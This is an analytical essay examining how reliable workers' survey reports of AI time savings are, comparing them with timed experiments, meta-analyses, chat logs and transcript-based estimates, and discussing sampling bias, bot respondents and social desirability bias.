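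*Echoes of AI* (2025) is less useful for judging AI savings, but it gives an idea of how loosely people's sense of their productivity matches the time they take. Developers extended code that other people had written, some of it with AI, and then rated their own productivity. One advanced programmer who took 134 minutes gave an average rating of 2.7, while another who took three hours gave 4.9 or 5. These are extreme cases out of 72, and harder inherited code may explain part of the difference.

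If METR is right that its trial is the only one to compare workers' estimates with measured times, nobody has published a case of timed workers reporting their savings accurately or underestimating them. That is only weak evidence that such workers don't exist. AI turned out to slow people down in the setting METR picked, so those who expected a gain could hardly underestimate its effect. A trial in which AI doubled people's speed might well find some who reported a smaller gain.

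### From timed tasks to surveys

Yu and colleagues' tasks last a minute or two, while most surveys ask about a whole week. On tasks this short, the time it takes to write a prompt can cancel any gain, so a saving of 7.5 seconds is almost no evidence of AI's value for a two-hour report. Errors in estimating these small savings may add up, though, because people use chatbots for many small tasks. Someone who uses one for ten such tasks a day, and overestimates each saving by 48 seconds, would overstate her saving by 40 minutes over a five-day week. That is about a third of the 1.92-hour weekly saving that the average AI user reports to Bick and colleagues. This calculation assumes that the error per task stays the same after months of use, which nobody has checked.

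Predictions also differ from recollections. In Yu and colleagues' studies, the people who predicted the times were mostly not the people who were timed. The studies can therefore show that the average prediction was wrong, but not which individuals were wrong or whether they would have noticed afterwards. METR's trial is better evidence on the last question, because the developers gave their 20% estimate after finishing the work.

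The finding that people judge their unaided time well is encouraging for surveys, since counterfactual questions are mainly about unaided time. But a worker also has to know how long she spent on her tasks with AI, and she can't work that out from her total hours. If a report took her two hours with AI but felt like one, and she correctly thinks it would have taken three by hand, she'll say she saved two hours when she saved one.

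People estimated unaided time well only on average. In the smaller study, they guessed 29 seconds too little for tasks such as summarising an article and 24 seconds too much for writing tasks, and these errors largely cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel for a worker who does mostly one kind of task, so a national average might be about right while comparisons between occupations were wrong.

METR's trial lasted longer and used real work, but it covers only expert programmers working on code they knew very well. Suppose a worker spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on tasks with AI. If she misjudges as METR's developers did, she thinks those tasks would have taken 10 / 0.80 = 12.5 hours by hand, and reports saving 2.5 hours. If AI slowed her down as much as it slowed them, the tasks would have taken 10 / 1.19 = 8.4 hours by hand, so she lost 1.6 hours. In Bick and colleagues' survey, she would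 pick two or three hours saved and would have no way to report a loss.

Subtracting 39 points from every survey figure would be a mistake, however. The typical survey answer is much smaller than the developers' estimate because it covers the whole week, including work done without AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported saving 3.8% of their working time. About half reported almost no change, and a few said AI had made their work take longer, which shows that workers can notice a slowdown when they have a way to report it. Unless AI slows people down on average, the 3.8% figure is at most 3.8 points too high, though an error that large would mean that AI had saved them no time overall.

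AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, make working time harder to measure. Some developers in METR's later trial found it difficult to log their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, answer email for an hour while it runs, and then spend 15 minutes checking the result. The task has taken 20 minutes of her attention, or 80 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken 90 minutes by hand, she has saved either 70 minutes or ten, depending on which she counts. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

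## Do survey averages match field experiments and usage logs?

Almost no one has both timed workers and asked them how much time AI saved, so economists usually compare the average survey answer with the average result of experiments on other people. Bick and colleagues make this comparison in *Mind the Gap*, and it is the main argument for trusting workers' reports. AI users in the seven countries they studied reported saving 5.8% of their working hours. The eight experimental studies used for comparison found gains of 5% to 96%, with an average of 31%.

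The 5.8% covers the whole week, including hours without AI, while the experiments cover only work done with it. So Bick and colleagues also calculated the saving per hour of use. The average user spent 3.19 hours a week using AI and reported saving 1.92 hours, or 0.6 hours per hour of use. They conclude that both figures are "broadly in line with existing experimental estimates".

### The eight studies

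Four of the studies gave people set tasks. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), software developers with GitHub Copilot finished coding tasks 55% faster than those without. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to college-educated professionals, and those with ChatGPT worked 40% faster and produced work of 18% higher quality. In a study by Choi and colleagues (2024), law students with GPT-4 took 12% to 32% less time, depending on the task, and the average uses 22% for this study. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks chosen to suit GPT-4, and those who could use it completed 12% more of them.

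The other four followed people doing their jobs. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues (2026) with nearly 5,000 developers at three large companies, access to AI raised the number of tasks completed by 26%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) found a 5% gain among taxi drivers who had AI route recommendations. Radiologists with an AI diagnostic tool read 96% more scans a month, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2026).

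Without the radiologists, the mean falls from 31% to 22%. The median of all eight studies is 20%. The radiologists and taxi drivers used specialised tools, whereas the survey's examples of generative AI were ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

One of the eight numbers looks like a mistake. Bick and colleagues say they excluded quality improvements from the average, but by their own description of Noy and Zhang's study, the 18% they entered for it is the gain in quality. The gain in speed was 40%, and using that instead raises the mean to 34% and the median to 24%.

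The eight numbers also mix two measures: some are cuts in the time a task takes, and others are increases in output. If AI cuts the time by a share s, output per hour rises by s / (1 − s), so a 40% cut in time is a 67% rise in output per hour. Conversely, a rise of g in output per hour is a cut in time of g / (1 + g). Workers report saving 0.6 hours per hour of use, which means they do in one hour with AI what would take 1.6 hours without it. That is a 60% rise in output per hour, or a 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5% cut in time.

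The table shows every result both as time saved and as increased output. The conversion treats Peng and colleagues' 55% as a cut in time, and assumes that people whose output rose didn't work longer hours.

| Study | Number in the published average | More output per hour | Less time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanazawa and colleagues (taxi drivers) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues (consultants) | 12% | 12% | 11% |
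| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (customer support) | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Noy and Zhang (writing) | 18% | 67% | 40% |
| Choi and colleagues (law students) | 22% | 28% | 22% |
| Cui and colleagues (developers at work) | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Peng and colleagues (set coding tasks) | 55% | 122% | 55% |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (radiologists) | 96% | 96% | 49% |
| **Mean** | 31% | 46% | 27% |
| **Median** | 20% | 27% | 21% |
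| **Survey, per hour of AI use** | 60% | 60% | 37.5% |

Measured in the same units, workers report larger gains than experiments typically found. Their 60% falls within the experimental range of 5% to 96%, but so would almost any positive answer. The 5.8% figure, a tenth as large, is also within that range. Bick and colleagues saw agreement between surveys and experiments, but Humlum and Vestergaard saw a conflict, because their Danish respondents reported saving 2.8% of their hours and experiments had found gains of 15% or more.

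Part of the gap may come from what workers count as using AI. Suppose a worker spends two hours, including half an hour in the chat window, on a report that would have taken her three hours by hand. An experiment would time the full two hours and measure a 50% rise in output. If she reports in a survey that she used AI for half an hour and saved an hour, she saved two hours per hour of use, a 200% rise. For the survey's 1.92 hours saved per week to match the experiments' 31%, users would have to spend about 6.2 hours a week on tasks involving AI, roughly twice the time they report using it. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the survey.

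The five-hour cap on answers, by contrast, can make the survey average too low. If people who chose four hours or more actually saved eight on average, the overall average would be about 0.8 hours saved per hour of use, even further above the experimental results.

### Gains in real jobs

The four studies with set tasks average a 57% rise in output per hour, close to the survey's 60%. The three workplace studies other than the radiology one average 15%. At that rate, 3.19 hours of AI use a week would save about half an hour, a quarter of what workers report. Seven studies are too few to settle this, but a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found a similar pattern among programmers.

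Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. It puts task times, code changes and lines of code on one scale. If a task takes 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, a g of 0.33 is a saving of about 17 minutes.

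Maier and colleagues' overall estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The estimate was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source estimates were not statistically significant, and they are imprecise because only three studies took place in companies and four in open-source projects. Still, the difference between settings was statistically significant and explained about 36% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks tend to be short and well defined, while real projects involve old code, coordination with other people and quality checks.

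The true effects also vary widely across studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.47 around a mean of 0.33. If they follow a bell curve, AI would make programmers less productive in roughly a quarter of settings. A survey of the whole workforce covers all of these settings, while the eight studies cover only the ones that researchers chose. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may pick settings where a gain seems likely, and that experiments without a gain may go unpublished. Their average also leaves out METR's trial, which found a 19% slowdown, equivalent to a 16% fall in output per hour. Including it would lower the published mean from 31% to 26%.

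Maier and colleagues tested for this kind of publication bias. Small studies give noisy results, so if researchers publish only the encouraging ones, small published studies will show larger gains than big ones. Maier and colleagues found this pattern, but when they used a second test to estimate how many missing studies would be needed to balance the results, the estimate was zero. They suggest that real differences between studies may explain the pattern instead. That is possible, particularly if the smaller studies are mostly laboratory experiments, but the second test can't rule out missing studies.

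Study quality may matter as well. Studies with a lower risk of bias in their design had an average g of 0.08, against 0.50 for the others, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.089). If it is real, the better evidence shows almost no average gain for programmers. The tools are now old, however, as the studies date from 2022 to 2025 and the most common tool was GitHub Copilot.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger meta-analysis that covers work of all kinds. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 estimates from 420 papers. On average, people working with generative AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

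This is good evidence that AI usually helps people in experiments, but only weak support for the time savings that workers report. The 1,955 estimates cover accuracy and creative quality as well as speed. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which may make publication bias worse, and they too found signs that small studies report larger gains. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they could have missed errors by the AI agents.

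### When averages agree and people are wrong

Even if the survey average matched the experiments perfectly, individual workers' reports could still be wrong. Suppose four workers actually save zero, one, two and five hours a week, and each of them reports saving two. The true and reported averages are both two hours, but only one worker is right. These answers would not help a company decide which workers should get an AI subscription.

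Averages can also match when every worker is wrong. The developers in METR's study thought AI had cut their time by 20%, close to the median saving of 21% in the eight studies after conversion, but AI had slowed them down.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the experiments don't measure what survey respondents are reporting. At work, people can choose to use AI only where they expect it to help, so their true gain per hour of use should be larger than on tasks a researcher picked. The tools have also improved since Noy and Zhang published their results in 2023, and Bick and colleagues ran their surveys in 2025 and 2026. The experiments are compatible with a true gain of 60% today, which would make workers' reports accurate, or 30%, which would mean they report double the true gain.

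New experiments won't easily fix this. In its later trial, METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and it calls the resulting estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect.

The comparison still rules out some errors. If the average AI user had claimed to work ten times as fast, the experiments would have made that very hard to believe. The survey answers also vary sensibly with use. Among people who used AI every working day, 29% reported saving four hours or more, compared with 17% of those who used it on several days and 6% of those who used it on one day. People answering at random wouldn't produce that pattern, but people who assume that more use saves more time would.

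An average also doesn't show how much workers differ. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, half of users reported almost no change, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%. Researchers need data on what individual people did to test answers like these.

### Survey answers and chat logs

Usage logs seem well suited to checking workers' reports, since they record what people typed. Most comparisons so far have been between groups. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (August 2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues compared the tasks US workers say they use AI for with the tasks AI companies identify in their chat logs.

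The survey showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. It asked which of these tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Bick and colleagues used four rounds of answers, collected between August 2025 and May 2026, to calculate how AI use was spread across 332 tasks. They compared the result with published figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

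| | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT logs | 0.11 | – | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of use in the largest task | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
| Share of use in the ten largest tasks | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |

These correlations are very low, but they are weak evidence against the workers' reports because the logs also disagree with one another. The correlation between the Claude and Copilot logs is only 0.08. A few tasks cause most of the mismatch, and in each comparison with the survey, a single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference. Correlations based only on the order of the tasks are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57.

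Bick and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to how the companies sort chats into tasks. O*NET describes most work by its purpose, such as preparing a legal document, and treats the editing involved as part of that task. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where it lists editing as a separate task. Software that classifies chats usually doesn't know the user's job, so it files a lawyer's request to tidy up a contract under editing. As a result, editing makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT use in the logs and 0.1% in the survey. The largest task in the survey, directing an organisation's operations, barely appears in the logs.

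Broader categories only partly fix the mismatch, so sorting is not the whole problem. With nine categories instead of 332, the correlation with the survey rises to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only to 0.20 for Copilot. Other differences probably matter too. The ChatGPT and Claude figures left out accounts that employers pay for, and the Claude figures date from March 2025, before the survey asked about tasks. The survey missed any use of AI outside a worker's ten main tasks.

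The two sources also count different things. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

chats = amount of the task in the economy × share of it done with AI × chats needed each time

Suppose equal numbers of people use AI to write an email and to build a spreadsheet, and the email takes one message and the spreadsheet ten. Spreadsheets would then make up 91% of the messages but only half of the uses. This gap matters most for ChatGPT, because OpenAI counts every message as a separate chat.

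Chat shares can't give a national productivity gain by themselves either. If every use takes the same number of chats, the gain is

a × (c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …)

where a is the share of all work done with AI, c is each task's share of chats and g is the gain on that task. Suppose half of all chats are about editing, with a gain of 10%, and half about coding, with a gain of 40%. The average gain is 25%. If people do 20% of all work with AI, national productivity rises by 5%, but if they do 5% of it with AI, the rise is 1.25%. The chat shares are the same in both cases. A company's logs contain no information about people who don't use its product, so economists who start from logs still need a survey to find a.

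### Time savings estimated from transcripts

The remaining unknown in that formula is g, the gain on each task. AI companies have tried to estimate it by having a model read conversations and judge how long the work would have taken without AI. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations from November 2025 or earlier and estimated, for each one, how many hours a competent professional would need without AI and how many minutes the user spent with it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

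An 80% cut in time means five times the output per hour. At that rate, the average user in Bick and colleagues' seven-country survey would save nearly 13 hours a week from 3.19 hours of AI use, rather than the 1.92 hours reported.

The estimate is probably too high, mainly because transcripts leave out the work users do after the conversation ends. In one group of conversations, users completed curriculum development tasks in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, a saving of 96%. If a teacher then spent an hour checking and adapting the material, the saving would be 74%. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses this work, and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well.

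Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The rank correlation between estimated and actual time was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers, who knew far more about the work. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This suggests that a model can roughly rank tasks by length. But Anthropic had no recorded times for the conversations, so the 80% figure is still untested.

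Estimates of time saved are also too high if they leave out failed tasks. Suppose AI does a 100-minute task in 20 minutes but fails one time in three, and the worker then does it by hand. The average time is about 53 minutes, so the saving is 47% instead of 80%. In January 2026, Anthropic published measures of how often Claude succeeds, and it cut its productivity forecasts by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude saved more time on complex tasks but also failed at them more often.

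METR is one of the few organisations to have compared estimates of AI speedup from transcripts with the same workers' own reports. In its study of seven technical staff, an AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR measured the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It also asked several of them, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made their work.

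The staff's own estimates were all lower than the transcript estimates, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. METR found the opposite in its trial. The staff's estimates may also have been more accurate, since the judge's figure was higher than theirs in most of the 34 cases where METR staff also estimated the time. But METR's staff know better than most people how easy it is to overestimate AI, so other workers might not have been as careful.

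Epoch AI, a research group, has also used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken by hand. Like METR, it treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

### Linking answers to logs

The obvious next step is to compare each worker's reported time savings with that person's own logs. JetBrains, a company that makes software for programmers, collected both kinds of data in the summer of 2026 but could not match them because its survey was anonymous. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses five weeks of logs for 404 of the company's engineers and a survey that asked 412 employees how many hours AI agents saved them.

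The logs recorded how many tokens each engineer used (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use), and the company's records showed each engineer's commits, or saved changes to the code. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th percentile).

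This could mean that much of the AI use achieved little, but commits leave out a lot of useful work. In 89% of the survey responses where technical staff evaluated a coding agent, they had also used it that week for work other than writing code, such as research or planning. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token use measures how much people work through agents, not what they produce. If they are right, linked logs could show whether a worker exaggerates how often she uses AI, but not whether she exaggerates the time it saves.

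Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that survey answers can be linked to usage logs. Anthropic matched about 9,700 survey responses to samples of each respondent's Claude sessions, using a method designed to protect their privacy. The published questions covered what share of their work AI could do and what they expected from it, not how many hours it had saved. The match also gave further evidence of the sorting problem. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved tasks that the classifier counted as management. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other kinds of work, which would mean that chat logs are a poor guide to who is using AI.

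## Who is missing from the surveys and the experiments?

Surveys and experiments, like usage logs, leave some people out. This distorts their results if the missing people would have gained more or less from AI than the people studied. Economists call this distortion a selection effect.

### Users and non-users

Workers mostly choose whether to use AI, and those who benefit from it are more likely to choose it. The table shows an invented country where only the two groups with the most to gain use AI.

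| Group | Share of workers | Hours AI saves, or would save | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 20% | 8% | Yes |
| Teachers | 20% | 4% | Yes |
| Nurses | 30% | 2% | No |
| Warehouse staff | 30% | 0% | No |

If 40% of workers use AI and everyone works the same hours, users might save 6% of their hours on average, while non-users would save 1% if they adopted it. A survey of users would give 6% even if everyone answered accurately. But if the whole country used AI, it would save only 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% = 3% of its hours.

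Bick and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting non-users as saving nothing, which here gives the correct current figure of 2.4%. The problem returns when forecasters estimate the savings from wider AI use. If the nurses start using AI, adoption rises from 40% to 70%. A forecaster who assumes that they will save as much as existing users would expect a national saving of 0.7 × 6% = 4.2%, but the true figure would be 3%.

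An experiment on social scientists suggests how much AI users and non-users can differ to begin with. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. In March 2026, it gave 400 randomly chosen researchers from this group access to Claude Code, and it surveyed them and a control group over the next six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents by choice. These early adopters produced more research than the non-adopters, and an AI grader scored their work higher. But the researchers randomly given Claude Code started only 14% more empirical projects than the control group and did not submit or post more papers. So at least some of the early adopters' lead probably comes from differences that existed before they adopted the agents.

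Six months is a short time to finish a paper, though, and the early adopters had had more practice. Many of the researchers who got free access also seem to have made little use of it. Of those offered access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering the tool, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it.

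Non-users don't always have less to gain from AI than users. Some may work for employers who don't encourage AI use, and Bick and colleagues found that employer encouragement was the strongest predictor of whether workers use it. In seven of the eight experiments they reviewed, less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain more than their colleagues. But those experiments compared people doing the same job, so they are little help in predicting whether a warehouse worker would gain as much as an analyst.

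### From a paid panel to a national average

Whether the survey counts users correctly also depends on who answers it. Bick and colleagues recruited respondents through Bilendi, a company that finds people online to take surveys, rather than drawing names at random from the population. Bilendi charged them between $1.74 and $3.89 for each completed survey. They received 4,720 to 5,203 usable responses per country in 2025 and 2,703 to 3,082 in 2026.

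People who sign up for such a panel are online and willing to answer questions for a small reward, so they may not be typical workers. Bick and colleagues first set quotas, so Bilendi aimed its invitations at particular groups to get roughly the right mix of gender, age, education, income and region. The researchers then weighted the answers to correct the imbalances that remained. Suppose 60% of a sample have a degree, compared with 40% of the country's workers. Each graduate's answer gets a weight of 40/60 = 0.67, and everyone else's gets 60/40 = 1.5. If 50% of the graduates in the sample use AI and 25% of the others do, weighting lowers the estimated adoption rate from 40% to 35%.

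Bick and colleagues used raking to weight their sample for many characteristics at once. A computer adjusts the weights until the sample matches the country's education levels, then its age groups. Matching on age slightly upsets the match on education, so the computer repeats the cycle until the sample matches on every characteristic.

Weighting can correct the mix of groups on a panel, but not differences between panel members and other people in the same group. If the graduates on the panel are keener on computers than other graduates, giving each of them less weight doesn't make them typical. Suppose that in the whole country only 40% of graduates and 15% of other workers use AI. The true adoption rate would be 25%, but the weighted survey would still give 35%.

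Researchers can look for this kind of error by comparing a survey with official statistics that its quotas and weights did not target. The US survey on which Bick and colleagues modelled theirs closely matches government data on hours, earnings, time with the same employer and working from home. Its figure for ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that picked home addresses at random and included people without internet access. In the seven-country survey, the correlation between the survey's mix of industries and the official mix averages 0.79 across countries.

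These checks make it unlikely that the panels are badly wrong about jobs and pay. They cannot show whether panel members get a typical benefit from AI, since a panel could have the right number of accountants but mostly ones who like new technology. The appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, contains a hint of this in US surveys from 2024. Among graduates, the most over-represented degree subject was computing, mathematics and statistics, and weighting improved the overall match on degree subjects only slightly. The nearest official comparison for time savings, the Census Bureau's survey, gave a similar average per user, so the panel's members don't seem to be very unusual, at least in the US.

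The comparison between countries is less reassuring. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked people in 2025 whether they had used generative AI for work in the past three months. Its adoption rates are within four percentage points of Bick and colleagues' for France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but differ by 9.9 points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. Italy's rate in the seven-country survey was 25.6% in early 2026, so if Eurostat's much lower figure is right and Italian users save as much time as they report, Italy's aggregate time saving is about half the published estimate.

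Bick and colleagues suspect that Eurostat's Italian figure is too low. In April 2024, another survey found that 20.1% of Italian adults had used AI in the past month. Use had been growing, yet about a year later Eurostat found that only 19.9% had used it in the past three months. Eurostat's wording may also explain some of the difference, because it asked about tools for creating content such as text and images. Whichever survey is wrong, its error is much larger in Italy than in France, which could change how the countries rank.

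METR's 2026 survey of technical workers used a convenience sample (people METR could easily reach) with no quotas. METR found them through GitHub (a website where programmers share code), university and conference directories, its staff's professional contacts and the social network X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

A response rate this low leaves a lot of room for selection bias. Suppose METR emails 10,000 engineers, of whom 2,000 get three times as much done with AI and 8,000 get 1.2 times as much. If 6% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, the response rate is 2%, and 120 of the 200 respondents come from the first group. The survey's median gain is then 3x, although the true median is 1.2x. METR warns that people who start and finish its survey may have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views about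 it. Some of them could be sceptics, so the bias may not be upward. Commercial panels have the same problem, but it is harder to see because nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation to join.

### Respondents who let AI answer

Some people on paid panels may use AI to answer the questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 with 250 US participants, recruited through Prolific and through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. Using records of typing and pasting, they estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used AI for at least one written answer. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI seemed to have used it.

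Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and they counted people as users even if they had used it only to correct their grammar. Still, the difference between the two websites is so large that the choice of panel clearly matters. Xu and Malkin recruited only in the US, and they note that participants in other countries might use AI differently.

Bick and colleagues used neither website for their seven-country survey. They dropped anyone who finished in under two minutes or would not promise to give their best answers. Bilendi's staff also removed between 3% and 8% of responses per country because they looked suspicious. A higher share could mean worse respondents or just more obvious cheating, so it is not a good measure of a panel's quality. In the US surveys of 2024, the panel company Qualtrics removed around 10% of responses. In each of those surveys, Bick and colleagues then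 found fewer than ten more responses in which a bot seemed to have written the description of the respondent's industry.

Bots have become harder to spot since 2024. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared AI models' answers to three real surveys with human answers. Existing detection software easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an AI agent played the same invented person throughout a survey. These agents still left traces in their behaviour that a combination of checks could detect. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants in 2025. When they tested some agents themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer.

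AI-written text is probably a minor problem for estimates of time saved, because the question is multiple choice and clicking an answer is quicker than asking a chatbot. Agents that fill in whole surveys would do more damage, particularly in countries where few people use AI. Suppose agents produced 5% of the responses in every country and always claimed the average user's time saving of 5.8%. They would contribute 0.29 percentage points to each country's average. Without them, the US estimate would fall from 2.3% to 2.1%, and the French one from 1.0% to 0.75%. The agents would therefore inflate the French estimate by a third and the US estimate by less than a tenth.

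### Developers who won't work without AI

Experiments tend to lose the opposite kind of person, someone who values AI too much to give it up. After its trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed developers down, METR began a second one that August, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February.

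The second trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR assigned the tasks as it had in the first trial.

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

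METR's main concern about its later trial is the developers and tasks it missed. A growing number of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR offered them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made this worse, because METR had offered $150 an hour in the first trial.

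Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. Over all ten, it saves her 12 of 40 hours, or 30%. If she enters her tasks in a trial but holds back two of those where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 22.5%. If she holds back all four, it measures 10%. Random assignment gives the right answer for the tasks she submits, but those tasks are no longer typical of her work.

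METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. It adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers probably include the most active AI users.

This argument assumes that developers can tell where AI helps them. In the first trial, they were wrong about the size of the gain but fairly good at predicting which tasks would benefit more. Data from the second trial suggest the same. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

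TFD also made a rough guess at the speed-up with the missing work included. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the trial, the speed-up would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speed-up and did not estimate the uncertainty. The true figure could still be higher, because AI may have sped up the tasks that developers refused to submit more than any they did submit.

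Other flaws in the trial make the estimate harder to interpret. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. If developers tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the recorded times without AI are too short and the trial understates the speed-up. Some developers also said that their code quality or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI. The trial understates the benefit if they did more thorough work with AI and overstates it if they did less thorough work.

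Selection can therefore raise survey estimates of the gain from AI and lower experimental ones. Survey estimates come from people who decided AI was worth using, while METR's second trial lost people who would not work without it. Part of the gap between workers' reports and workplace experiments could therefore exist even if every worker answered accurately. The size of that part is hard to tell, because most of the eight experiments Bick and colleagues compared with their survey tested older tools, at a time when fewer people depended on AI.

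METR has considered several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

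METR has already tried a third option, which is to give everyone the same task. In the pilot study in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast.

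The pilot avoids both main problems with the second trial, because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back a task. But it compares a newer model with an older one, while surveys ask workers to compare AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, but measuring the 1.5 would again require people to work without AI. The pilot also covers only one well-defined programming task, and programmers have tended to gain more from AI on such tasks than in their everyday work.

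## Do workers hide or exaggerate what AI does for them?

Even a survey that reached every kind of worker would be inaccurate if people didn't answer truthfully. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good to the asker, an employer or colleagues. Everyone knows which answer looks bad in a survey about drink-driving, but with AI it depends on the workplace. Someone whose colleagues think AI is for lazy people has a reason to hide using it, while someone whose manager rewards enthusiasm has a reason to exaggerate how much it helps.

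Hiding and exaggerating distort different parts of the national estimate, because

aggregate time saving = share of workers who use AI × average saving per user

Workers who hide their AI use lower the reported share of users, and workers who exaggerate its benefits raise the reported saving per user. In the invented country below, half of all workers use AI and save 4% of their hours.

| | Workers who say they use AI | Reported saving per user | Aggregate time saving |
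|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| A fifth of users hide it | 40% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Users overstate the saving by a quarter | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Both | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |

If some workers hide their AI use and those who report it overstate how much time it saves, the two errors can cancel out and leave the total correct, but the trend can still mislead. If AI loses its stigma and the hidden users start reporting their use, but everyone still overstates the saving, the reported figure could rise, for example, from 2.0% to 2.5% even though nobody is working any faster.

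### Students and their friends

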